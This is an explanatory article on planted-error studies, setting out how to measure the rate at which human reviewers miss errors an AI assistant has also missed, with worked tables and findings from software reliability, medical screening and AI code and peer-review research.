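# Using planted errors to measure how often human reviewers miss what an AI assistant has missed

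## What a planted-error study measures

A planted-error study measures how well people or software find mistakes. The experimenters put known errors into a piece of work, hand the work to whoever normally checks it, and count how many each checker finds. The idea comes from radar surveillance and early software testing. Researchers now also use it to study people who check work with an AI's help. In these studies, the most useful number is the chance that the person misses an error, given that the AI missed it.

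A developer is about to approve a change to a program. An AI assistant has left three comments on the change, and the developer deals with all three. The change also contains a fourth problem that the assistant did not comment on, a loop that stops one item too early. How likely is the developer to find that bug?

According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company's Copilot assistant now accounts for more than one in five code reviews on its site, where programmers store and share code. Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews. Some of the code in those reviews is sound and some presumably isn't, but the developer can't tell which from the lack of comments.

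The records that such a system normally keeps can't provide the answer either. GitHub tracks whether developers give a comment a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and whether they fix the flagged issue before merging the change into the main program. Both measures require a comment, so a bug that neither the assistant nor the developer noticed looks the same in the log as code without bugs. Some of these bugs are discovered months later, when the program fails, but they are a poor sample because they include only bugs that caused problems someone could trace. GitHub also tests Copilot on known code issues, but testing the assistant alone gives no information about the developer.

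Collecting bugs from past reviews has a similar problem. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes such a collection at OpenAI, made up of ChatGPT programming answers that a human rater had marked down for a clear fault. The paper notes that people find these bugs relatively easy to spot, since a person had already caught each one. A researcher can use such a collection to measure how often an AI misses what a person caught, but it contains no examples of what the person missed.

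Planting errors avoids this problem. The experimenter knows the planted bug is there, so a reviewer who approves the code without mentioning it has missed a known error.

### The terms and the table

The *assistant* is the AI system, or older software, that checks the work and points out possible errors. The *reviewer* is the person who checks the same work and makes the final decision about it. A *planted error* is one that somebody put into the work on purpose. A *natural error* is one that nobody planted, whether or not anyone has found it.

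A *miss* is a failure to catch an error that is present, so a study needs a firm rule for what counts as a catch. McAleese and colleagues checked whether each written critique caught one particular bug, specified in advance. Under that rule, a long critique that makes sensible remarks only about other parts of the code does not count as a catch.

A further difficulty is that reviewers sometimes notice an error and then let it through. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, planted errors in the system's ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and raised *false alarms*, reports of an error where there is none, on 10% of the correct ratings. Yet experts who recognised a bad rating often left their own rating unchanged. An error that a reviewer noticed but still approved is a miss if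 the study is about final decisions, and a catch if it is about attention. Either rule is defensible, but the experimenters have to choose one before they start counting.

Once they have a rule, every error in the study falls into one of four cells:

| | Reviewer catches it | Reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant catches it** | A | B |
| **Assistant misses it** | C | D |

The letters stand for numbers of errors. The fourth bug in the developer's program belongs in the bottom row, and the open question is whether it goes into C or D. Two rates come out of the table:

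- The *conditional miss rate* is the share of the assistant's missed errors that the reviewer misses too, or D ÷ (C + D).
- The *joint miss rate* is the share of all errors that both of them miss, or D ÷ (A + B + C + D).

The conditional miss rate and the joint miss rate are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator. The conditional rate shows how well the reviewer protects against errors the assistant has missed. A company that wants to know what share of its bugs gets past both checks needs the joint rate. If the assistant misses very little, the joint rate will be low even if the reviewer catches almost none of what it misses, so a company looking only at the joint rate could wrongly believe that the reviewer is also a working safeguard.

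Both rates are conditional on an error being present, so neither is the probability that a piece of approved code contains a bug. That probability also depends on how many bugs the programmers wrote.

Ordinary records hold some information about A, B and C, because in each of those cells the assistant, the reviewer or both flagged the error. They hold none about D, which is the numerator of both rates. Multiplying the assistant's overall miss rate by the reviewer's estimates the share of errors in D correctly only if the two miss errors independently, and often they do not.

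### Why oversight of AI needs this number

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' outputs, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. As the outputs get longer and harder to judge, developers can give raters an AI that points out flaws or does part of the checking, which Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call "rater assistance" in *Human-AI Complementarity*. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to build such critics into its rating process. It is unclear how far the leading developers have taken this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using "scalable oversight" protocols, which include AI critics, in production. Wherever raters do work this way, an error that both the critic and the rater miss enters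 the training data as correct work, and training then rewards the model for producing more like it. Raters' mistakes are not rare. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, people looked again with the critique in hand, and in 24% of those cases they found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person checked "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was only 6%. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the critic had picked out the first as suspect. Still, the second reviewers who worked without a critique found few of the faults.

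Average accuracy is a poor substitute for the conditional miss rate, because accuracy can improve while the conditional miss rate gets worse. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them oversight tasks such as recognising deception or an unsafe plan by an AI agent. They took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. Human accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with an assistant, based on Google's Gemini, that split each question into smaller parts. That gain came entirely from questions that Gemini answered correctly on its own. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so the conditional miss rate, counting a wrong human answer as a miss, rose from about 64% to 78%.

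A different kind of help, a list of candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, was associated with a similar drop in accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong, from 36.7% to 20.6%, while overall accuracy barely changed. Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so the assistance may not account for the whole drop. They also sorted the questions by the answers each model gave on its own, which could differ from the advice a rater saw. The pattern is still worrying, because a human overseer's main job is to correct the model when it is wrong.

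### Where the method comes from

Weinberg (1971), in *The psychology of computer programming*, proposed that a computer system should insert random errors into a program under test, record where they were, and hide the record from the programmer. The rate at which the programmer found the inserted errors would then estimate the rate at which he was finding the unknown ones. Weinberg called this "bebugging". He borrowed the idea from SAGE, the American air-defence system, whose operators lost alertness because they watched radar screens for eight hours at a stretch for very rare events. To keep them alert, the system put artificial aircraft on the screen, and because it controlled when they appeared, it could also score each operator.

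Weinberg was mostly interested in motivating and training programmers. A programmer with a bebugged program knows that it contains errors and that somebody else put them there, so looking for them doesn't hurt his pride. Weinberg also admitted that the analogy with radar is weak in one respect, because nobody can simulate a real bug as well as a radar system can simulate a real aircraft.

Around the same time Harlan Mills, at IBM, turned the idea into a way of counting. Polytechnic Institute of New York's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the suggestion to Mills's internal memoranda and explains it as a loan from wildlife biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them, puts them back and catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carries tags, then the tagged fish are probably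 about a fifth of the population. Mills's version adds marked individuals from outside, in the form of planted errors. A survey of software testing that the US National Bureau of Standards published in 1981 gives his estimate, which in words is:

*natural errors present = natural errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found*

The share of planted errors that a tester finds is an estimate of the tester's catch rate. If the tester catches natural errors at the same rate, dividing the number of natural errors found by that rate gives an estimate of the original number.

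The Polytechnic Institute of New York report gives an example. A program has 80 natural errors, though the tester does not know this, and the experimenter plants 20 more. The tester finds 25 errors, 6 planted and 19 natural. The tester has therefore caught 30% of the planted errors, and the estimate is 19 × 20 ÷ 6, or about 63 natural errors, which is 17 too few. If the 25 errors had included 5 planted ones, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and with 4 it would have been 105. With numbers this small, finding one more or one fewer planted error changes the estimate a good deal.

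If a tester finds every planted error and no natural ones, having planted more errors gives more confidence that the program is free of errors. Under Mills's formula, that confidence is the number of planted errors divided by one more than that number, so nine planted errors give 90% and 99 give 99%.

The weak point of every planted-error study is whether the planted errors resemble natural ones, and planting more errors does not correct a mismatch. As the National Bureau of Standards survey points out, the estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally likely to go undetected. If the planted errors are easier to catch, the tester's catch rate looks better than it is and the formula underestimates the number of natural errors. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of the planted errors that put a rating two points off and 55% of those that put it four points off, so an experimenter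 who planted only the larger errors would have reported nearly twice the catch rate of one who planted only the smaller ones.

Mills used the catch rate to estimate how many errors were left in a program. In a study of a reviewer and an assistant, the catch rate is itself the result, and the experimenters calculate it separately for the errors that the assistant missed. McAleese and colleagues came close to this design when they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. One of their reasons was that people may struggle to spot the important issues an AI critic misses. The conditional miss rate measures how often reviewers fail to spot them.

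### The order of a study

The experimenters first calculate how much the assistant's and the reviewer's misses could overlap, given their separate miss rates. They then choose and plant errors, trying to match the kinds that occur naturally. Some reviewers see the assistant's output and others work without it. This comparison is needed to tell whether reviewers miss an error because it is hard for everyone or because the assistant did not flag it. After the review, the experimenters fill in the table and calculate the conditional miss rate with a margin of uncertainty, which is often wide because a good assistant misses few errors. They also test whether the assistant and the reviewers miss the same errors more often than chance would produce. They can then compare their results with earlier experiments on human reviewers and decide how far a rate measured on planted errors holds for natural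 ones.

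## Why two accuracy figures do not give the joint miss rate

Suppose experimenters plant 200 errors in a set of programs. An AI assistant checks the programs and misses 40 of the errors, or 20%. A reviewer checks the same programs without seeing the assistant's output and misses 60, or 30%. These figures do not determine how many errors both of them missed.

The obvious answer is 12. The reviewer misses 30% of errors, so the reviewer should miss 30% of the assistant's 40, and the joint miss rate should be 20% × 30%, or 6%. That is correct only if the errors the assistant missed are no harder for the reviewer than the rest. Suppose the experimenters go through the records and count 28 joint misses instead. The full table is then:

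| | Reviewer catches it | Reviewer misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant catches it** | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| **Assistant misses it** | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The reviewer missed 28 of the assistant's 40 missed errors, so the conditional miss rate is 70%. Of the 160 errors that the assistant caught, the reviewer missed 32, or 20%. The reviewer's overall miss rate of 30% is a weighted average of these two rates and describes neither well. The joint miss rate is 28 ÷ 200, or 14%, more than twice the 6% obtained by multiplying the assistant's and reviewer's overall miss rates.

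Many other tables fit the same two averages. All 40 of the assistant's misses could be among the reviewer's 60, which would make 40 joint misses and a conditional miss rate of 100%. Or the reviewer could catch all 40 and miss 60 of the errors that the assistant caught, which would make no joint misses. Any whole number in between is also possible. A company that knew both averages exactly would therefore know only that its conditional miss rate was between 0% and 100%.

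The reviewer in the example is still worth having, because only 28 errors get through both checks, compared with 40 through the assistant alone. But multiplying the average miss rates would have given an estimate of 12.

### How separate work produces shared misses

The assistant and the reviewer never saw each other's findings, so neither can have misled the other. Their misses can coincide anyway, because some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose that 50 of the 200 errors are hard and 150 are easy:

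| | Errors | Assistant misses | Reviewer misses | Expected joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | 50 | 34 (68%) | 40 (80%) | 27.2 |
| **Easy** | 150 | 6 (4%) | 20 (13.3%) | 0.8 |
| **All** | 200 | 40 (20%) | 60 (30%) | 28 |

Within each group, the two checkers miss errors independently. The reviewer misses 80% of the hard errors whether or not the assistant missed them, so the expected number of hard errors that both miss is 80% of the assistant's 34, or 27.2. The same calculation for the easy errors gives 0.8, for a total of 28. The dependence appears only when the groups are combined. Since 34 of the assistant's 40 misses are hard errors, an error the assistant missed is probably hard, and the reviewer will probably miss it too.

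The same reasoning works for any number of groups, or for errors that all differ in difficulty. Let *a* be the chance that the assistant misses a particular error and *r* the chance that the reviewer misses it. If neither sees the other's output, and nothing else links their work on that error, the chance that both miss it is *a* × *r*. The joint miss rate is the average of *a* × *r* over all the errors. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a correction, which statisticians call the covariance:

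*joint miss rate = assistant's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate + covariance of a and r*

The covariance is the average, over all the errors, of how far *a* lies above or below its average multiplied by how far *r* lies above or below its own. For a hard error in the example, *a* is 0.48 above average and *r* is 0.50 above, so the product is 0.24. For an easy error, both are about 0.16 below average, so the product is about 0.027. A quarter of the errors are hard, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.027, or 0.08. Adding this to the 0.06 from multiplying the two averages gives the joint miss rate of 0.14.

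The covariance can also be negative, in which case two checkers together miss fewer errors than multiplying their miss rates predicts. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) derives the formula for two ways of finding faults in a program and applies it to a planted-error experiment on simulated railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs, 27 by reading the code and 36 by running tests. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, at 0.004. In the second it was −0.038, so a code reader and a tester together would miss 17.9% of the faults, compared with the 21.7% that multiplying their miss rates gives. In that program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers missed one fault, while 81% of the code readers but only 28%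 of the testers missed another. No student did both jobs, so the joint miss rates are calculated from the separate miss rates for each fault, and eight faults per program are too few to show whether the covariance is usually positive or negative.

Two checkers of the same kind can't benefit in this way. If both have the same chance of missing each error, the covariance is the variance of that chance, which is never negative. In the second railway program, two code readers working separately would both miss 25.3% of the faults. A code reader and a tester would both miss fewer, even though the testers were a little worse on average. A less accurate assistant can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if it catches what the reviewer tends to miss.

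### The experiments with independently written programs

Engineers first worked out this argument for software. In "N-version programming", several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input, so the method is very reliable. A version failing on an input is like a checker missing an error, and two versions failing on the same input is like a joint miss.

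Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption directly. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and strictly instructed them not to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program to avoid filtering out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

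Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at their chosen confidence level.

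Some of the students made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer after the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot a case in which three points lie on a straight line. That omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs. In other cases, different mistakes caused programs to fail on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced these shared failures to special inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of the problem. A joint miss by an assistant and a reviewer could likewise have two different causes. The assistant might miss a bug because the relevant code is in another file, and the reviewer might miss it because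 it occurs only when a list is empty.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that independently developed program versions fail independently only if every input that comes up in use is equally difficult. They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60% of the time. If someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins, each coin lands tails half the time. Two independent coins would both land tails 25% of the time, but these do so 26% of the time, because a tail on one makes the 60% condition more likely.

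With rare failures the effect can be far larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs, in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying that rate by itself predicts that two such programs will fail together about 3 times in 100,000, but they actually do so 370 times. Once one program has failed, the chance that the other fails on the same input is therefore about 64%. This chance is so high because no version fails on most of the inputs the programs handle, so a failure shows that the input is one of the few difficult ones.

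Knight and Leveson's critics objected that students are not professional developers. Knight and Leveson replied that many of the students had worked as programmers, and that the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Another objection concerns the size of the effect. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that the missile program combines many conditions with a logical "or", so a wrong value for one condition often doesn't change the output. The inputs on which it does are the same for every version, so unrelated mistakes show up on the same inputs. Bishop suggests that this may make the missile program close to a worst case. The tenfold excess in joint failures is therefore a poor guide to what to expect elsewhere, although Eckhardt and Lee's result doesn't depend on it.

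Developers sometimes hope to avoid the problem by using different methods or tools. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to versions that teams write by different methods, and showed that using different methods can reduce joint failures. But two tools with different names may work in much the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI systems as the programmers, using five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry tests, 27 never failed on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

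A single geometric mistake accounted for much of this. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs from different coding tools where both programs had failed at least once. In more than half of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a majority vote among three failed on 131. A company that buys its code-writing AI and its code-reviewing AI from different vendors should also expect some benefit, but it can't assume that the two fail independently.

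### Why comparing two lists of finds is no substitute for planting

Capture-recapture, the well-known fish-counting method that Mills adapted, can also be used without planted errors, which seems to save the work of planting them. The assistant and the reviewer each check the same material for natural errors, and someone compares their lists. If the lists overlap heavily, the checkers have presumably found nearly everything, and if they barely overlap, many more errors must remain.

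In the 200-error example, the assistant found 160 errors, the reviewer found 140, and 128 were on both lists. Together they found 172. Of the reviewer's 140 finds, the assistant had also found 128, or 91%. If the assistant finds 91% of all errors, then its 160 finds imply a total of:

*160 × 140 ÷ 128 = 175*

The estimated number of remaining errors is 3, but the actual number is 28. The assistant's real catch rate is 80%, but it looks like 91% because the reviewer's finds are a biased sample, with too many easy errors that the assistant also catches.

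The formula works when the two checkers are independent. With 12 joint misses instead of 28, 112 errors would be on both lists, and 160 × 140 ÷ 112 is exactly 200. If the misses never coincided, 100 errors would be on both lists and the estimate would be 224, which implies 24 remaining errors when there are none. The formula can be wrong in either direction, and you can't tell which from the lists alone. They show only that both checkers found 128 errors, the assistant alone found 32 and the reviewer alone found 12, which fits 3 joint misses or 28 equally well.

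Two checkers can agree on most of their finds because the same errors are easy or hard for both, even if many errors remain. The mistake is therefore most tempting when the results look best. A manager who saw two checkers agree on 128 of 172 finds might well conclude that the code was almost clean. With planted errors, the experimenter can count the ones that neither checker found.

### A reviewer who sees the assistant's output

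In ordinary use, the reviewer sees what the assistant found and must judge how much that opinion adds. Here too, people can wrongly treat the two opinions as independent. Alex Moehring, a researcher interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists used an AI tool to read chest X-rays. The radiologists treated the AI's assessment and their own as separate evidence, although both came from the same image. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its assessment made them less accurate.

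When the assistant's output can change the reviewer's behaviour, the covariance formula no longer describes only shared difficulty. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) proposed a model of this situation based on breast cancer screening. The assistant is software that marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and the reviewer is the specialist who looks at the X-ray and the marks and decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. The model covers only patients who have cancer, so the assistant misses if it fails to mark the cancer, and the reviewer misses if they fail to recall the patient.

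Strigini and colleagues first considered a procedure in which the reviewer examines the X-ray alone and looks at the marks afterwards. They doubted that reviewers would keep the two steps apart in practice, so their main model makes no assumption about how the marks affect the reviewer. It splits the cases by whether the assistant succeeded:

*final miss rate = (assistant's catch rate × reviewer's miss rate on what it caught) + (assistant's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on what it missed)*

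The last rate in the formula is the conditional miss rate. The final miss rate differs from the joint miss rate because it also includes cases where the reviewer looks at a correctly marked cancer, decides that it is harmless and sends the patient home.

The reviewer's two miss rates usually differ, and Strigini and colleagues call the difference *t*. It is the reviewer's miss rate when the assistant misses, minus the reviewer's miss rate when the assistant succeeds. If *t* is 1, the reviewer is right exactly when the assistant is right. If *t* is 0, the reviewer does equally well in both situations. With *t*, the formula becomes shorter:

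*final miss rate = reviewer's miss rate on what the assistant caught + assistant's miss rate × t*

The first term limits how much a better assistant can help. Even if the assistant marked every cancer, the reviewer would still miss some of them, and only a change in the reviewer could reduce that number.

Because *t* varies from case to case, Strigini and colleagues write it *t*(*x*), where *x* is a kind of case, and apply the formula to each kind separately. They illustrate this with two kinds. The numbers are invented, though Strigini and colleagues describe their size as realistic:

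| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Assistant's miss rate | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reviewer's miss rate when the assistant misses | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Reviewer's miss rate when the assistant succeeds | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| *t*(*x*) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Final miss rate | 0.143 | 0.605 |

The final miss rate in the field is 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605, or 0.189. (A trial with a larger share of difficult cases would give a higher figure from the same rates.)

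Suppose that the assistant's designers can cut its misses to a tenth, but only for one of the two kinds of case. The easy cases look like the better choice, since they are nine times as common and account for more of the assistant's misses. The final miss rates are from Strigini and colleagues, and the other two columns follow from their numbers:

| | Assistant's miss rate | Conditional miss rate | Final miss rate |
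|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 10.4% | 46% | 0.189 |
| A tenth of the misses on easy cases | 4.7% | 80% | 0.187 |
| A tenth of the misses on difficult cases | 6.7% | 22% | 0.171 |

Improving the assistant on easy cases more than halves its overall miss rate but hardly changes the outcome for patients, because the reviewer usually catches the easy cancers it misses, nearly as often as those it marks. Improving it on difficult cases helps patients far more, even though its overall miss rate remains higher than if it had improved on easy ones. A hospital that chose between the two improved assistants by accuracy alone would therefore choose the one that helps patients less.

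The conditional miss rate rises from 46% to 80% after the assistant improves on easy cases, even though the reviewer behaves exactly as before on each kind of case. The assistant now misses mostly difficult cancers, which the reviewer was always likely to miss. A higher conditional miss rate after an upgrade is therefore not proof that reviewers have become careless.

In their model, Strigini and colleagues kept the reviewer's two miss rates fixed when they changed the assistant, but they warn that people may pay less attention once they trust a tool. They thought this less likely in cancer screening, because cancers are rare and the software seldom misses one, so reviewers have few chances to notice that it has improved. A developer who sees an AI reviewer's comments every day has many more chances to notice. The model also leaves out false alarms, which often increase when designers tune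 a detector to miss less.

Also, *t* does not measure the harm done when the assistant fails to flag an error. In the 200-error example, the reviewer missed 70% of the errors that the assistant missed and 20% of those that it caught, so *t* is 0.5, the same as for the difficult cancers. But that reviewer never saw the assistant's output, so the assistant can't have influenced any of those decisions.

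## Choosing and planting the errors

The 200-error example assumed 50 hard errors and 150 easy ones. In a real study, the experimenters set those numbers when they choose the errors, often without knowing it, which affects the conditional miss rate they measure. So before the review starts, they have to list the kinds of error they want, decide how many of each to plant, make them, and check that each one is a real error and that the editing left no trace that gives it away.

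### Which kinds, and how many of each

Most experimenters begin with a list of kinds of error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), a study of AI tools that review psychology papers, uses 62 categories drawn from existing checklists, ranging from statistical mistakes to unjustified claims about causes. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covers papers from eight fields and uses four broad categories: small changes to formulas, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments.

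In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract each paper's main claims and then alter the text to undermine one of them. They did not use a taxonomy of errors, because a fixed list covers only some possible mistakes and may not suit a given paper. Their method produces only errors that matter to the paper, so it leaves out the minor errors that reviewers also have to catch.

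The kinds of error planted affect the result because assistants catch some kinds much more often than others. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, tested the AI system that reviewed 22,977 submissions to the AAAI-26 conference. On a separate set of 783 planted errors, the system caught 76% of those that made a paper technically incorrect but only 45% of those that concerned the paper's significance. An experimenter could have obtained any overall catch rate between 45% and 76% by varying the *error mix*, the proportions of the different kinds.

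Ideally, planted errors would occur in the same mix as natural ones, but for most kinds of work nobody knows that mix. Litvak spread the errors evenly across the categories and names the unknown natural mix as a weakness of the study. Experimenters who record the kind of each error can at least reweight the results later.

Whoever plants the errors also has to decide how many to put into one piece of work. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used four kinds of error at three levels of severity, which made 12 errors for each of their 30 papers. One paper had too few equations for the three mathematical errors, so the total was 357. A subtle numerical error, for example, is a number whose second decimal place differs between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one is a set of percentages that adds up to more than 100. They spread each paper's errors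 over three copies, with no more than four in each, and left a fourth copy clean to measure false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues put all of a paper's errors into a single copy, with a median of 46 per paper. That may do little harm when only software checks the paper, but a person who found ten mistakes in the first few pages would suspect a test and read the rest differently.

### Four ways of making an error

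| Method | What the experimenters do | What it tends to over-represent |
|---|---|---|
| **By hand from a taxonomy** | Write an error for each kind on the list | Textbook mistakes that are easy to name |
| **By language model** | Have a model pick a passage and make it wrong | Errors that language models readily notice |
| **By deletion** | Remove something the work needs | Gaps, as opposed to false statements |
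| **By reuse** | Take an error that somebody once found in real work | Errors that people can find and describe |

A taxonomy gives the experimenters the most control. A program can even make the simplest kinds of error without a person's help, by swapping one operator for another. But such errors are easier to catch than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) compared the two on the same 42 computer chip designs, using natural bugs that language models had made while writing the designs. Twelve AI models reviewed each design with each type of bug. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews, but missed the swapped operator in only 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that natural bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, whereas a swapped operator is a single, visibly wrong symbol.

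*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a much larger gap for ordinary software. The assistants' F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of reports that are correct, was 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. But the planted bugs were short, and the assistants did far worse on large changes in general, so size may explain part of the gap. Mahmud's comparison is more informative because the designs were identical.

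Language models can generate errors for planting in large numbers. In Nguyen and colleagues' procedure, a program first collects passages that could hold an error, such as equations and proofs. One model picks some of them, rewrites them and explains what is now wrong. The program discards edits that change nothing or break the formatting. A second model checks the rest, and the program inserts those that pass. This produced 3,365 errors in 74 papers.

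The model that wrote the errors chose the longest equations about twice as often as the shortest, and it flipped signs and operators more often than it altered numbers. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the models that made and checked the errors may resemble the models under test, so the set may favour mistakes that language models can detect. Such a study leaves out errors that no language model would produce, and an assistant might well miss those in practice. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes one way to make the errors more like human ones, which is to train the model on pairs of human-written programs, one correct and one faulty.

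Reusing natural errors avoids having to invent them, but the records are often poor. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested their reviewing system on papers that their authors had withdrawn, using the withdrawal notes as the answer key. One note mentioned only "a flaw in Lemma 9". The system had questioned the proofs of Lemmas 7 and 9, and the automatic judge did not count that as an exact match. Even under a more lenient rule, the system found the problem in only 26% of the withdrawn papers, although it caught more than 70% of the contradictions that a language model had planted in papers' main claims. That gap does not purely reflect the difference between natural and planted errors, because most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while Teo and colleagues had built the system for machine learning.

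Each method has a different bias, so it is safer to use several and report their results separately than to rely on one.

### What assistants miss when text disappears

Litvak's first set of errors was too easy, and ordinary language models caught nearly all of them. To make the errors subtler, Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needed, and another removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

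The final set had 100 errors, ten in each of ten papers. Between March and June 2026, Litvak ran the papers through several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A language model then judged which comments matched a planted error. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst, Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Refine.ink caught only 57, but it caught more of the errors that the best system missed than any other system did. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors.

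All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about pre-registration (publishing an analysis plan in advance) and its assurance that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. A careful reader would ask whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results, but none of the systems did. If the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking missed errors independently, all of them would miss only about one error in 6,500. Several are versions of the same model, so their misses are unlikely to be independent, but seven in 100 still suggests that some omissions are hard for all of them. Litvak did not test any human reviewers, so it is unknown whether people would notice these omissions.

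Litvak also did not check all 100 errors by hand or count false alarms. False alarms matter here because the systems that caught more errors tended to comment more. GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning caught 66 errors but made 704 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were correct.

Nguyen and colleagues got similar results with a different method. On a subset of 24 papers, their best configuration, an open-source reviewing program running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors. Six models run under the same program together caught 83.3%. The best configuration caught 85% of the experimental errors but only 47% of the small changes to formulas, although a reader can check many of those within a single equation.

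The two studies planted different kinds of error in different fields, and Litvak's figure depends on how far the revisions went after the first set proved too easy. The results therefore don't show that AI reviewers catch about 71% of errors in scientific papers.

### Errors that require outside knowledge

Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments on AI code review in which the choice of errors changed the result. Each used five short functions with one planted bug in each function, and the assistant reviewed every function five times. In the first experiment the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude caught all of them every time. An experimenter who used only these bugs could not calculate a conditional miss rate, because the assistant left no errors for a reviewer to find.

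The second experiment used code that looked reasonable but broke the conventions of a particular industry. Claude caught three of these bugs in every run and another in four out of five runs. It never caught the last one, a method of estimating interest rates between two known points that is fine as general mathematics but wrong by bond market standards.

In the third experiment, Zietsman gave four assistants a new set of such bugs. One function swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap in all five runs, while Claude missed it in all five and each time said the swapped times were correct. Another function broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes, and none of the four assistants ever caught it.

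Zietsman chose the bugs to test the idea that assistants fail where conventions are obscure, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures happen, but they are relevant to choosing which errors to plant. An aviation engineer might spot the fuel bug at once, while a programmer who has never worked on aircraft has no more information to work from than Claude had. The conditional miss rate for such errors therefore depends heavily on what the reviewers know, so the experimenters need reviewers with the same knowledge as the people who do the job in practice.

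Litvak, Nguyen and colleagues, and Zietsman measured only how well assistants catch planted errors. Their results show how many errors fall in the bottom row of the table, but not how many of those a reviewer would catch (C) and how many a reviewer would also miss (D).

### Checking that each error is real

An edit meant as an error may turn out to be harmless. Competent checkers have no reason to flag it, so it usually ends up in cell D as a joint miss. Suppose 10 of the 28 joint misses in the 200-error example are not errors. Without them, the assistant missed 30 errors and the reviewer missed 18 of those, so the conditional miss rate is 60% instead of 70%.

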